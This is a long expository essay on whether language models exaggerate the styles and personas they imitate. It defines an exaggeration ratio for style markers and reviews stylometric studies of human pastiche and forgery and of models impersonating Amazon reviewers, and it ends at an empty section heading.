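# When and why language models exaggerate the personas they imitate

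## What caricature means and how it is measured

People who imitate a famous writer or public figure often exaggerate the features everyone notices, such as an accent or a catchphrase. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are now often used for imitation. Users ask for a letter in the style of Jane Austen or a tutor who talks like a pirate, and companies train models to keep up a particular character in every conversation. It is not obvious whether models exaggerate too, because an imitation can overdo one feature and underdo another.

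*The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of how people and AI systems judge literary style, includes exercises in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, retells a small incident on a Paris bus in different styles. The Cockney version opens "In the S blimmin' bus, round rush hour", putting the slang between the letter of the bus route and the word "bus". Many readers will hear a stereotype of a Londoner, though some Londoners may say "blimmin'" that often, in which case the model copied them fairly. The passage may also lack grammatical features that real speakers use all the time and outsiders never notice. Judging whether it is a caricature requires a definition of caricature and features to count.

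### Exaggeration and individuation

Perkins (1975), in *A Definition of Caricature and Caricature and Recognition*, defined a caricature as "a symbol that exaggerates measurements relative to individuating norms". The definition was written for portrait drawings but also applies to prose. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) quotes it and takes from it two criteria, exaggeration and individuation, for detecting caricature in language models. By these criteria, a caricature is an imitation that exaggerates the features that distinguish its target from others.

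For Perkins, a drawing exaggerates a feature when the subject's true measurement lies between the drawing and a norm, usually the average of some population. So a caricaturist makes a strong chin stronger and a weak chin weaker, and a mimic exaggerates a terse writer by being even terser. For caricature, Perkins also requires individuation, meaning that the norm should distinguish members of the population from one another. Perkins imagined a style of cartoon in which every nose gets longer. Such drawings exaggerate, but they caricature nobody because they change every face in the same way. A model that gave all its characters the same excess of metaphors would be doing something similar.

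The norm depends on the population, and sometimes the artist has to choose which norm to use. Perkins noted that an artist drawing a rather flat profile can compare it with the average human profile and flatten it further, or compare it with a straight line and deepen its contours. Either drawing might be a recognizable caricature, although the first is flatter than the real profile and the second is less flat.

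Caricature is easily confused with parody, pastiche, forgery and stereotype. Parody typically mocks its target. Perkins considered requiring caricature to be humorous but decided against it, because some Nazi propaganda drawings of Jews were too vicious to be funny. Pastiche imitates a style openly, without the intent to deceive that defines forgery or the mockery typical of parody. These three terms concern the imitator's purpose, whereas caricature concerns how an imitation relates to its target and a norm, so a forger can produce a caricature by accident. A stereotype is a generalization about a social category. A caricature may depict a stereotype, as Cheng and colleagues observe, but a stereotype need not involve exaggeration. A simulated farmer who grumbles about the rain draws on a stereotype even if real farmers grumble just as much.

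An imitator may also miss a feature, reproduce it too weakly or shift it in the wrong direction. These failures are not caricature, but real imitations mix them with exaggeration. Perkins's strict definition requires a caricature to exaggerate on some scales and be accurate on the rest, but he applied it with tolerance. David Levine's drawing of Samuel Beckett as a buzzard exaggerates his nose and neck while shrinking his ears, because a buzzard with large ears would look absurd. Perkins still counted it as a caricature. That tolerance is sensible for drawings, but it means that an imitation can count as a caricature and still fail on some features. Anyone who wants to know what a model gets wrong therefore has good reason to measure each feature separately.

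### Markers, norms and the exaggeration ratio

A style marker is a countable feature of writing, such as a word, a punctuation mark or sentence length, whose rate differs between writers. Salient markers are those that readers notice and associate with the target, such as "blimmin'" for Cockney. Habitual markers, such as "of" or "but", are those that readers and the writers themselves seldom notice. A marker's norm is its average rate in a comparison population.

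With those three rates (the imitation's, the target's and the norm) the exaggeration ratio follows directly:

k = (imitation − norm) / (target − norm)

Suppose novelists of some period use "upon" once in a thousand words on average, and the target uses it twice. An imitation that uses it three times has k = (3 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 2, so it departs from the norm twice as far as the target does. A k of 1 is an exact match with the target, anything above 1 is overshoot, and anything between 0 and 1 is undershoot. A k of 0 means the imitation matches the norm, and a negative k means it departs from the norm in the opposite direction from the target.

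Psychologists have used the same arithmetic to draw caricatures. Rhodes, Brennan and Carey (1987), in *Identification and Ratings of Caricatures*, described each face by 169 points, compared it with an average face of the same sex, and enlarged or shrank all the differences by a fixed proportion. Enlarging the differences by half gives a k of 1.5. Shrinking them by half gives a k of 0.5, which they called an anticaricature. Graduate students who tried to name members of their own department from the drawings were fastest with the caricatures, slower with the accurate drawings and slowest with the anticaricatures, but equally accurate with all three. They also picked a caricature as the best likeness. In a later experiment with photographs of seven famous faces, reported in *Perception and recognition of photographic quality facial caricatures*, the best likeness was exaggerated by 4.4 percent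 on average, a k of about 1.04.

If a slightly exaggerated likeness looks more faithful than an accurate one, a model's imitation of Austen could convince readers and still be exaggerated. Both experiments used faces, and prose may work differently, but they are reason enough to count stylistic features in the text as well as ask readers for their judgment.

Some markers vary much more than others, so scholars who study style by counting usually convert rates into z-scores. The literary scholar John Burrows built a widely used method on z-scores, and *Testing Burrows's 'Delta'* describes the arithmetic. The analyst takes a word's frequency in the text under test, subtracts its mean frequency in the whole set of texts, and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the texts typically scatter around that mean. If the standard deviation for "upon" is 0.5 per thousand words,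 the target in the example has a z-score of 2 and the imitation has a z-score of 4. The norm is now zero, so k is the imitation's z-score divided by the target's, which is 4 / 2 = 2, as before.

The ratio is unreliable when the target is near the norm, because the denominator is then close to zero. If a writer uses "upon" 1.05 times per thousand words, the norm is 1, and an imitation uses it 1.3 times, then k = 6. That would count as extreme exaggeration, though the imitation adds only one "upon" every four thousand words. If another sample of the same writer gave 0.95, k would be −6. Perkins gives a similar explanation for the old remark that people with ordinary features are hard to caricature. Their measurements fall on the norm, so no direction counts as exaggeration. So k is worth computing only for markers on which the target clearly differs from the norm. For other markers, the difference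 between the z-scores is safer.

A badly chosen norm can cause a less obvious error by making an overshoot look like an undershoot. Suppose the target uses five semicolons per thousand words and the imitation uses six. Then k is 1.5 when measured against modern novelists who average three, but 0.75 against eighteenth-century novelists who average nine.

Some studies of machine prose use a ratio that is easy to misread as a measure of caricature, although it includes no target. In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) divided the rate of each of 24 features in models' ordinary output by its rate in human-written text. Across 13 models, headers appeared at 16,853 percent of the human rate and semicolons at 3.2 percent. One small model accounts for nearly all of the header figure; the other twelve average roughly eight times the human rate. Mahapatra notes that genre explains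 part of the gap, since people ask chatbots mostly for explanations while the human texts are of every kind. The ratio describes models' default style, but it cannot show whether an imitation overshoots its target. If a model uses a marker at three times the human norm and the target uses it at six times the norm, the model is still undershooting, with a k of only 0.4.

### Why a distance score cannot detect caricature

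Burrows's Delta compares two texts with a single number. Stein and Argamon, in *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta*, repeat his definition: Delta is the mean of the absolute differences between the z-scores of a set of words in one text and those of the same words in another. Burrows designed it for questions of authorship, where the candidate with the lowest Delta is the most likely author.

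Using Delta to grade imitations as well has a problem, although it seems natural because a low Delta means a close match. An invented example with only two markers shows the problem.

| Text | z-score, marker 1 | z-score, marker 2 | Delta from target | k, marker 1 | k, marker 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Imitation A | 4 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Imitation B | 0 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 0 | 0.25 |

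A distance score alone cannot detect caricature because it doesn't show whether an imitation overuses or underuses a marker. Imitations A and B both miss the target by 2 on the first marker and by 1.5 on the second, for an average of 1.75. But A uses the first marker twice as much as the target does, while B doesn't use it at all.

Subtracting one z-score from another cancels the norm, which appears in both, and leaves only the difference between the two texts divided by the standard deviation. Stein and Argamon made this point to explain why Delta works as a scaled distance. It also means that Delta cannot measure caricature, because exaggeration in Perkins's sense is a departure from a norm.

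Averaging the ratios doesn't solve the problem either. Imitation A's two ratios, 2 and 0.25, have a mean of 1.125, which looks like a nearly perfect likeness because the overshoot on one marker offsets the undershoot on the other. Only a report of each marker's ratio would show both errors.

The result also depends on which words are counted. Burrows's *Never Say Always Again* uses the two hundred most frequent words in its texts, few of which carry much content. These are mostly habitual markers, which work well for attribution because an imitator is unlikely to think of them. But a mimic could use the target's favorite catchphrase three times as often as the target does and barely change the frequencies of these words.

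### How a language model takes on a persona

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one and adds it to the text. The model learns to do this in the first stage of training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls pre-training. Developers feed it an enormous amount of text and adjust it until it predicts well how a passage continues. Good predictions depend on who is speaking. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), continuing a speech by Barack Obama requires some model of Obama, and continuing a forum thread requires some grasp of how each participant writes. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) explains that a speaker's traits, values and style persist from one document to the next,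 so inferring them makes the speaker's text easier to predict. The ability to write in the voices of many different people is thus a by-product of learning to predict what they write.

A persona is the character, person or type of person that a model is asked or trained to speak as, and a persona prompt is a text instruction that asks for one ("You are a market trader from the East End"). The prompt becomes part of the text that the model continues, which makes continuations that would plausibly follow the description more likely, but it does not change the model itself. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used such prompts to elicit 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, and asked each the same 240 questions. A second model then judged whether each answer fully took on the role, took it on while still identifying as an AI, or did not take it on at all. Without a persona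 prompt, a chatbot speaks in its default character, which developers give it in a later stage of training called post-training. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes the prompt from the behavior it elicits, which is useful here because the prompt names a persona but does not determine how strongly the model will express it.

Post-training can change the model using examples or scores. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect demonstrations and train the model to give more probability to the tokens in them. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the goal formally as minimizing the average of −log p, where p is the model's probability for the demonstrated response. Suppose one in five of the demonstrated replies contains "blimmin'". The average is lowest when the model also uses the word in one reply in five, and it rises if the model uses the word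 more or less often. In reinforcement learning, the model instead produces its own outputs, which are scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In *What Broke & Why*, a practical book on post-training, Verma (2026) distinguishes scores from a program, such as a test that computer code must pass, from scores by a learned judge. No program can easily check whether a reply sounds like a Londoner, so scores for style tend to come from a learned judge, called a reward model.

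A score does not specify how often a marker should appear. If the judge prefers replies with slang, training keeps rewarding more slang. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that a model trained on reward alone would, at the optimum, put all its probability on the single highest-scoring output. Developers therefore commonly add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. With the penalty, according to the derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), the best attainable model multiplies the starting probability of each output by exp(reward / β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose the starting model uses slang in 20 percent of its replies and the judge gives those replies one extra point. At β = 1 the share rises to about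 40 percent, and at β = 0.25 to about 93 percent. The increase depends on the judge's preference and on β, neither of which is based on how real Londoners talk.

### What to expect of an imitator

Looking back over a quarter of a century of counting words, Burrows wrote that an imitator will "reproduce or exaggerate some features of the original, overlook some others", and keep many personal habits. He expected this mixture to stay fairly even from the beginning of a text to its end. His cases included the chapters that Arthur Quiller-Couch added to Robert Louis Stevenson's unfinished *St. Ives*.

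A feature that the imitator reproduces has a k near 1, and an exaggerated feature has a k above 1. If the imitator overlooks a feature, it appears at an ordinary rate and k drops toward 0. The imitator's own habits are harder to detect because they appear on markers where the imitator departs from the norm but the target does not, and k is unstable there. Finding them requires a sample of the imitator's own writing, such as a novelist's other novels or text a model writes in its default character.

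Burrows was writing about people, and he didn't quantify his expectation. The same counts can test it on human imitators and on language models, though the two may get different habits wrong. A human mimic works largely from what they noticed, and may never think about how often the original uses "of". A language model learned by predicting every token, including common words like "of", so it could in principle reproduce the habits that people overlook.

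## What human pastiche and forgery show

The belief that imitators exaggerate the styles they copy rests mostly on impressions of parody. Stylometry, the study of style by counting, could test this belief, but scholars have usually used it to see whether an imitation can be distinguished from the original. It usually can, but that is weak evidence of exaggeration, and only a few studies show whether the imitators overdid or underdid the style.

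### Books continued by other hands

When Stevenson died in 1894, he left thirty chapters of the adventure novel *St. Ives*. Quiller-Couch finished it, adding about 30,000 words to Stevenson's 100,000. To test whether the change of author was detectable in the most common words, Burrows collected 72,000 words of other fiction by each man and 12,000 words by each of thirty other writers, all of it first-person narrative like *St. Ives*. He divided the novel into overlapping segments of 6,000 words and used Delta to find which of the thirty-two writers each segment resembled most. Stevenson ranked first in nearly all of the first ninety-eight segments and Quiller-Couch in all the rest, so the imitator had kept his own habits in using common words, which readers seldom notice.

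Even so, Quiller-Couch's chapters were closer to Stevenson than to any of the thirty outsiders. But Quiller-Couch was also often the second-best match for the chapters Stevenson wrote, so his ordinary prose was already close to Stevenson's. The resemblance in his own chapters therefore comes partly from his usual style rather than from imitation. His Delta scores also don't show whether he overshot Stevenson on some words while falling short on others.

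Several writers have imitated the Romanian author Mateiu Caragiale, who died in 1936 with his novel *Sub pecetea tainei* unfinished. In the 1970s Radu Albala claimed to have found the ending, and a few experts thought it matched Caragiale's style. After months of excited discussion, Albala admitted that he had written it himself to see whether he could deceive the public. Eugen Bălan continued another of the novel's storylines as an exercise. In 2008 Ion Iovan published an imaginary Caragiale diary that copied many phrases word for word from the novels.

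Dinu, Niculae and Șulea (2012), in *Pastiche detection based on stopword rankings*, compared works by these three with Caragiale's own. They also included Ștefan Agopian, whom critics regard as a close stylistic successor but who never tried to continue the novel. They ranked 120 very common words by frequency in each text, then added up the differences in rank between each pair of texts to get a distance. A word that is most common in one text and third most common in the other adds two to the distance. A clustering program then merged the nearest texts, and then the nearest groups, until two groups remained, one with Caragiale's works and one with everyone else's.

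Dinu and colleagues assumed that faking a style introduces a consistent bias, which new imitators would share with earlier ones. If so, Caragiale's imitators might all err in the same direction, for example by exaggerating the same features. But Agopian fell into the imitators' group even though he hadn't written a pastiche. The successors also wrote decades after Caragiale's death, and changes in ordinary Romanian prose since then could have drawn them together. Deciding between these explanations would require texts by Caragiale's contemporaries, which the comparison lacks. Its result for habitual markers is more secure. Albala satisfied experts without reproducing Caragiale's ranking of common words, and Iovan's borrowed phrases didn't bring him into Caragiale's group.

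Some pastiches pass some statistical tests of authorship. Gilbert Adair's *Alice Through the Needle's Eye* (1984) is a third adventure for Lewis Carroll's heroine, and Brennan and Greenstadt note in *Practical Attacks Against Authorship Recognition Techniques* that comparisons with the originals gave mixed results. Two standard measures of vocabulary richness, Yule's K and Orlov's Z, distinguished Adair from Carroll. But Z also distinguished Carroll's two *Alice* books from each other, so a difference in Z does not necessarily mean a different author. Principal component analysis, which looks for the directions in which texts vary most, showed that the main differences in word frequency were not due to authorship. Tests based on cumulative sums, which follow a feature's running total through a text, failed to separate the two writers in most cases. A discriminant analysis, which looks for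 the combination of measures that best separates known groups, did distinguish the pastiche from the originals.

Those tests may have failed because Adair was very good at pastiche or because the tests were poor. The cumulative-sum method in particular has a doubtful record. *Adversarial Stylometry* (Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt, 2012) recounts that lawyers used it in many English court cases before its accuracy was heavily criticized. Even so, the failures are a reason not to assume that a pastiche gets every habitual marker wrong.

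Sigelman and Jacoby (1996), in *The not-so-simple art of imitation*, examined only the main elements of Raymond Chandler's style and ignored his small, telling idiosyncrasies. The works they cite include Chandler's novels and magazine stories, and new stories about his detective Philip Marlowe by other crime writers in a 1988 anthology. Indicators of the main elements were enough to detect the pastiches, even though one might expect imitators to do best on the features that made the author famous. So the imitators had missed something central to Chandler's style, but detection alone doesn't show how their writing differed from his.

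### Twelve amateurs and Cormac McCarthy

The best evidence on direction comes from people who were not professional writers. Brennan and Greenstadt tested whether they could fool software that identifies authors. Each volunteer submitted about 5,000 words of their own formal writing, such as school essays and work reports, and wrote a passage intended to hide their style. They then read about 2,500 words of Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road* and imitated it in about 500 words, describing their own day in the third person from the moment they got out of bed. The writing took only 30 to 40 minutes.

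McCarthy was a convenient target because his mannerisms are easy to see. A typical sentence from the sample, "Charred and limbless trunks of trees stretching away on every side," has no main verb. One participant noticed this and described a morning with "Across the hall, toothbrush, shower."

In *Detecting authorship deception*, Pearl and Steyvers compared twelve of these imitations, each between 478 and 521 words long, with 80,262 words of McCarthy and about 63,000 words of the imitators' ordinary writing. They plotted four markers for all three groups. The table expresses their results as the exaggeration ratio k, with the imitators' ordinary writing as the norm.

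| Marker | Where the imitations fell | k |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical diversity (different words divided by all words) | Close to the imitators' own habits, well above McCarthy | Near 0 |
| Share of adjectives | Close to the imitators' own habits, well above McCarthy | Near 0 |
| Share of verbs | Changed, but not enough to match McCarthy | Between 0 and 1 |
| Average sentence length | Changed, but not enough to match McCarthy | Between 0 and 1 |

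None of the four overshot, but the two values near zero are less reliable than they look. Lexical diversity falls as a text gets longer, because the writer keeps repeating words like "the" and introduces fewer new ones. McCarthy's samples averaged 3,210 words, more than six times the length of the imitations, so he would probably have scored higher in a 500-word passage. The adjective count is unreliable because Pearl and Steyvers included possessives such as "his" and "her", and a third-person account of someone getting up and washing is bound to contain many of them.

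Sentence length and verb frequency are better evidence, although the task may have made the imitators look more skilled than they were. Their ordinary samples were essays and reports, and people are likely to write shorter sentences with more verbs when they switch from essays to stories. Some of the shift toward McCarthy's style may therefore have come from writing a story rather than from imitating him. Even so, the imitators fell short of McCarthy on both measures.

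A later replication supports this suspicion about the task. In *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, Wang, Juola and Riddell (2022) ran a version of the study with new writers and added a control group, which the earlier work lacked. They confirmed that imitating McCarthy makes writers harder to identify, but concluded that the earlier work had overstated the effect.

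The imitations undershot, yet in Brennan and Greenstadt's tests between 68 and 91 percent of them passed as McCarthy, depending on the method. They could pass because the software only had to choose the nearest of a few candidates. Suppose that on some marker the volunteers' ordinary writing has a z-score of 0 and McCarthy's has a z-score of 2. The dividing line is then at 1, so an imitation at 1.2 falls on McCarthy's side with a k of only 0.6. An imitation at 3, with a k of 1.5, falls on the same side. In such a test, an imitation passes if it goes more than halfway to McCarthy, no matter how far it overshoots him.

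Pearl and Steyvers set a harder test, in which the program judged whether two sets of text had the same author. It identified every imitation, but that perfect score is also somewhat suspect. One of the 81 features was total word count, which differed between the short imitations and the long McCarthy samples regardless of style.

Brennan and colleagues later repeated the exercise with 45 people recruited online and paid up to five dollars each. This larger group wrote shorter sentences, chose simpler words, and used more verbs and personal pronouns than in their ordinary writing. The extra pronouns probably came from the instruction to write in the third person. These changes are relative to the writers' own prose, not McCarthy's, so they show what people altered but not whether they altered it enough.

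Participants said they had aimed for descriptive and grim language. Afroz, Brennan and Greenstadt, in *Detecting Hoaxes, Frauds, and Deception in Writing Style Online*, print the opening of one attempt, which uses three adjectives in a single phrase: a man "reached a cold and pallid arm from beneath the pitiful bedspread." Yet by Pearl and Steyvers's count, McCarthy used a smaller share of adjectives than his imitators did. If the count is even roughly right, anyone who added adjectives to sound like him made their writing less like his in that respect. Readers may notice the kind of adjective ("charred", "limbless") rather than the number. A mimic who responds to that impression by using more adjectives would produce a negative k on a marker they believed they were copying.

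Afroz and colleagues also found that the words that best distinguished imitations from ordinary prose included "atop", "beneath", "underneath" and "beside". Stylometrists usually class such words as function words and treat them as hard to control. But a writer setting a bleak scene can choose "beneath" deliberately, so whether people overlook a marker is a safer basis for calling it habitual than its part of speech.

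### Prize-winning Hemingway and Faulkner

Even if amateurs fall short of an author's style, skilled imitators might exaggerate it. Afroz and colleagues gathered 18 winning entries from the International Imitation Hemingway Competition and 15 from the Faux Faulkner Contest, all from 2000 to 2005, along with sixteen 500-word excerpts from each novelist's books. They analyzed the texts using several hundred features, including letters, punctuation, function words, parts of speech and common word sequences.

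A program trained on genuine Hemingway, Faulkner and McCarthy assigned each imitation to one of the three. It attributed 84 percent of the winners' Hemingway imitations to Hemingway, 67 percent of their Faulkner imitations to Faulkner, and 47 percent of the paid volunteers' McCarthy imitations to McCarthy. Guessing would give about 33 percent. But when the program had to separate contest entries from genuine excerpts, it was right about 87 percent of the time. Most winning entries were therefore closer to their target than to the other two novelists, but most still differed from genuine excerpts.

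Afroz and colleagues did not break down that difference feature by feature for the contest entries, so these figures are not evidence of overshoot. The entries themselves are more suggestive of it. In one of the Hemingway pieces, the hero becomes a war hero, gets drunk and falls for a Red Cross nurse before breakfast, then goes on safari and shoots "four elephants, three lions, nine penguins". Hemingway did not write about hunting penguins, but he did write about war, drink, nurses and big game, though seldom so close together.

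A Faulkner entry is more instructive because it looks exaggerated but may not be. It uses a single 108-word sentence to describe Piglet, of the Winnie-the-Pooh stories, standing in the dust. The sentence is much longer than Faulkner's average, but it is modeled on the opening sentence of *Absalom, Absalom!*, which is slightly longer at about 120 words.

### What the imitator wants

Critics were arguing about this kind of exaggeration long before anyone measured it by counting words. Nyqvist's study of literary pastiche, *Double-Edged Imitation* (2010), begins with a passage that Jean de La Bruyère added to his satirical *Les Caractères* in 1690. In it, La Bruyère imagines what the essayist Michel de Montaigne would have said about the awkwardness of meeting an acquaintance in the street. Two short sentences lead into a very long, rambling one. So that nobody would miss the imitation, La Bruyère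 labeled it, set it in italics, and used old-fashioned spellings such as "estre" for "être".

A century later Jean-François Marmontel complained that the language was certainly Montaigne's but that it circled endlessly around one idea. Montaigne was sometimes long-winded, Marmontel wrote, and "that is what La Bruyère imitated, the flaw." Gérard Genette, whose twentieth-century account of literary pastiche has been especially influential, saw no satire in the passage and considered it a faithful pastiche. Nyqvist's position is between the two: La Bruyère distorted nothing, because Montaigne's essays contain plenty of such labyrinthine sentences, but the style looks faintly ridiculous amid La Bruyère's own crisp prose, in a book that had earlier advised people who want to report rain to say "It rains".

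Marmontel and Genette can both be right, as some invented figures show. Suppose one sentence in ten is labyrinthine in Montaigne's essays as a whole, one in three in his most rambling pages, and one in fifty among other writers. La Bruyère's passage has one in three. Measured against the rambling pages, k is 1, which fits Genette's view that the pastiche is faithful. Measured against the essays as a whole, k is (0.333 − 0.02) / (0.1 − 0.02), or about 3.9. La Bruyère could copy each sentence accurately and still exaggerate Montaigne's style overall if he copied only the most rambling pages.

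A short pastiche almost forces that choice. In 500 words or fewer, a writer who wants readers to recognize Faulkner can't rely on long sentences appearing at their usual rate. Parodists have a reason to go further, since the audience has to recognize the target and laugh at it. Forgers have the opposite incentive, because their readers may be looking for signs of fraud, such as an overused mannerism. Albala's case fits this account. According to Dinu and colleagues, people became suspicious because critics already considered the man who had found the manuscript one of Caragiale's closest followers.

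Some forgers have no individual to copy. Thomas MacMaster, a 40-year-old American man, wrote a blog called "A Gay Girl in Damascus" as Amina Arraf, a Syrian-American woman he had invented. Afroz and colleagues found that he had kept Amina's style separate from his own with some success. He had posted to an online discussion group under both names for years, and when they tested Amina's posts there, the software attributed none of them to him. Amina used more capital letters and modal verbs such as "can", while MacMaster wrote longer sentences with more adjectives and adverbs. But the software attributed 54 percent of the blog's posts to MacMaster, either because he was less careful there or because there was more text. Practice had let him change many of his habits, but some still showed in a long piece of work. Amina didn't exist, so there are no true rates against which to measure whether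 he exaggerated her style. To calculate k for her, a researcher would first have to decide which real women to compare her with.

We can't conclude that purpose explains the difference between the McCarthy volunteers, whose task was to pass as someone else, and the contest winners, who were writing comedy, because the groups differed in too many other ways. The volunteers in the larger group earned five dollars at most and wrote on a set topic, whereas the first prize for Hemingway included tickets to Florence and dinner for two, and the entrants picked their own subjects. Many of the winners were professional writers, and judges had chosen their entries as the best. A fair test would ask the same writers to imitate the same author twice, once to amuse people and once to deceive them, which none of these studies did.

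### Why exaggeration helps recognition

Experiments on faces give some support to the idea that a mimic who wants to be recognized should exaggerate. In a study by Rhodes and colleagues, graduate students named caricatures faster than accurate drawings, but no more correctly. The arithmetic from the McCarthy example may partly explain this. Suppose again that a target has a z-score of 2 on some marker and the alternative the reader has in mind is at 0, so the dividing line is at 1.

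| Imitation | z-score | k | Distance beyond the dividing line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undershoot | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Accurate copy | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Caricature | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |

Readers don't count markers, so their quick impression of how often one appears can easily be wrong by a whole unit. An error of that size can bring the accurate copy down to the dividing line and push the undershoot well past it, but the caricature stays well within the target's side. With more time the impression improves, and readers eventually name all three correctly. That would explain why caricature made the students faster but not more accurate. This is only a sketch of how a reader might decide, and prose has many markers at once, but the explanation doesn't depend on anything specific to faces.

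An imitation can be easy to recognize without being a good likeness. The caricature in the table is as far from the target as the accurate copy is from the dividing line. People in the photograph experiment chose only a very slight exaggeration as the best likeness of a famous face. A contest judge who has to spot Hemingway within a paragraph will tolerate, and may reward, much more exaggeration than an editor deciding whether a newly found manuscript is genuine.

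For exaggeration to help, the audience must also have some impression of the marker. Overdoing McCarthy's sentence fragments helps readers who remember them. An imitator who wants to be recognized has no reason to overdo McCarthy's use of "of", because only a stylometrist would notice.

### Predictions for the two kinds of marker

The human evidence suggests that imitators undershoot on habitual markers. Quiller-Couch and Caragiale's successors wrote for different purposes and with different levels of skill, but their use of common words still distinguished all of them from the writers they imitated. The best first guess for how often an imitation will use a marker is therefore the imitator's own usual rate, not the average across all writers. If that rate is already close to the target's, as it seems to have been with Quiller-Couch, the imitation will look better than the imitator's effort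 alone would have made it. Adair's case makes this prediction slightly less certain.

Salient markers are harder to predict, because noticing a feature isn't enough to make writers exaggerate it. The McCarthy volunteers almost certainly noticed his short sentences, and they shortened their own, but not as far as he does. Sentence length may be especially hard to overdo because a writer has to resist habit throughout the piece, whereas a catchphrase, a safari or a stray "blimmin'" is quick to insert and can go anywhere. If that difference in effort matters, writers should overshoot mainly on features they can add one at a time, and mainly in short pieces for an audience that enjoys recognizing the target. They should fall short on features that run through every sentence, even obvious ones. This explanation is a conjecture, because none of the studies of human imitators measured k separately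 for these two kinds of salient marker.

Human limits also contribute to this pattern. The volunteers had about half an hour, a single sample to read, and a lifetime of writing in their own way. If effort and attention are what hold people back, a language model, which doesn't get tired, should come closer to the target on sentence length and common words. If a model still undershoots on those markers, the cause must be something other than inattention.

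## How closely prompted models imitate individual writers

A language model prompted to imitate a writer may have been pre-trained on that writer's books, and its prompt can include long samples. Even so, prompted models fall short of the writers they imitate on many stylistic markers. They also add habits of their own, some of which are easy to mistake for caricature.

### A hundred Amazon reviewers

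Famous authors are a poor test of imitation from samples, because a model may have already learned their work in training. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, used ordinary people instead. From 2,144 people who had each posted at least six Amazon reviews, they picked 100 whose style was especially consistent. They gave each of six models three reviews by one person and asked for a new review of 600 to 900 words about a different kind of product. They used two prompts, one with minimal instructions and one that added guidance on style and told the model not to copy sentences or phrases. They ran the tests in December 2025 and January 2026, and newer versions of the models have since been released.

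Gupta and Ishihara graded the imitations with a neural network that other researchers had trained on Reddit posts to recognize authors. It turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts by the same person should get similar lists. The distance between two texts depends on the angle between their lists, treated as vectors, and is 0 when the vectors point the same way. An imitation counted as a success if its distance from the target's reviews was below 0.2648, the cutoff that best separated pairs of reviews by the same person from pairs by different people. The ranges in the table cover the two prompts.

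| Text compared with the target's reviews | Average distance | Share below the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Another review by the same person | 0.197 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 0.296 to 0.305 | 29 to 36% |
| A review by a different person | 0.371 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.370 to 0.385 | 2 to 3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek 3.2 and two versions of GPT 5.2 | 0.447 to 0.532 | 0 to 3% |

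Four of the models were farther from the person they were imitating than a random stranger would be. Undershooting alone can't explain this, because an imitation that goes only part of the way from an ordinary review to the target should be no farther from the target than the ordinary review was. So these models' reviews probably have features outside the normal range of human reviews. Those features could be exaggerated quirks or the models' own habits, and a distance score doesn't distinguish between these, for the same reason that Delta doesn't.

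Some evidence suggests that the models are showing their own habits rather than exaggerating each person's. A model that exaggerated a hundred different people should produce reviews that differ widely from one another. But when Gupta and Ishihara plotted all the texts on a two-dimensional map, most models' reviews clustered in their own regions, away from the human ones. Such maps can distort distances, but a second test supports the same conclusion. Using only single words and word pairs, a classifier correctly identified whether a review came from a human or from a particular one of the six models about 87 percent of the time.

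Typography may explain part of that success. Several contractions, such as "I've" and "don't", appear twice in the list of the classifier's most useful features, probably because some texts have curly apostrophes and others have straight ones.

An unusual style did not reliably make a reviewer easier or harder to imitate. But five of the six models came significantly closer to reviewers whose samples resembled one another, perhaps because three similar reviews give a model a clearer pattern to follow. All hundred reviewers were unusually consistent, so most people would probably be harder to imitate than these results suggest.

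### Success by copying

Gemini 3 Pro did best largely because it copied. With the simple prompt, 743 of its sentences exactly matched sentences in the sample reviews, nearly four per review. The prompt that forbade copying reduced the total only to 690.

People repeat themselves too, so Gupta and Ishihara also compared three of each person's reviews with the other three. They found 58 exact matches across all hundred people, or about one for every five reviews.

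Gupta and Ishihara measured looser copying with a Jaccard score, which divides the number of three-word sequences that two sentences share by the number that appear in either. One reviewer wrote "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini wrote the same sentence with "the developers" in place of "fitbit". Together, the two sentences contain ten different three-word sequences and share five, so the score is 0.5. They took the highest score for each reviewer and averaged these scores. Gemini's average was above 0.9 with both prompts, compared with 0.33 for the reviewers' own repetition.

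Copying can make any measure of resemblance misleading. A copied sentence has the target's punctuation, common words and quirks, so it gets a k near 1 on all of them, even if the model can't write a new sentence in the same style.

Copying can also exaggerate. One of the lines Gemini copied was "And THAT is all that matters to me". Suppose the reviewer uses that line in one of every three reviews and a model puts it in every new one. The line would then appear three times as often as in the real reviews, even though each copy is exact. La Bruyère's imitation of Montaigne had the same problem if he copied only Montaigne's most rambling pages. Gupta and Ishihara didn't check whether Gemini copied emphatic lines more often than others, so this is only a possibility.

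The other five models had the opposite problem. Even with the prompt that didn't forbid copying, they scored between 0.15 and 0.29, below the reviewers' own 0.33. Reviewers have pet phrases that they use for any product, and these models mostly didn't reproduce them. The shortfall is probably smaller than it looks, because the human score compares three reviews with three others, while each imitation is a single review and so has fewer chances of a close match.

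### Features that models underdo

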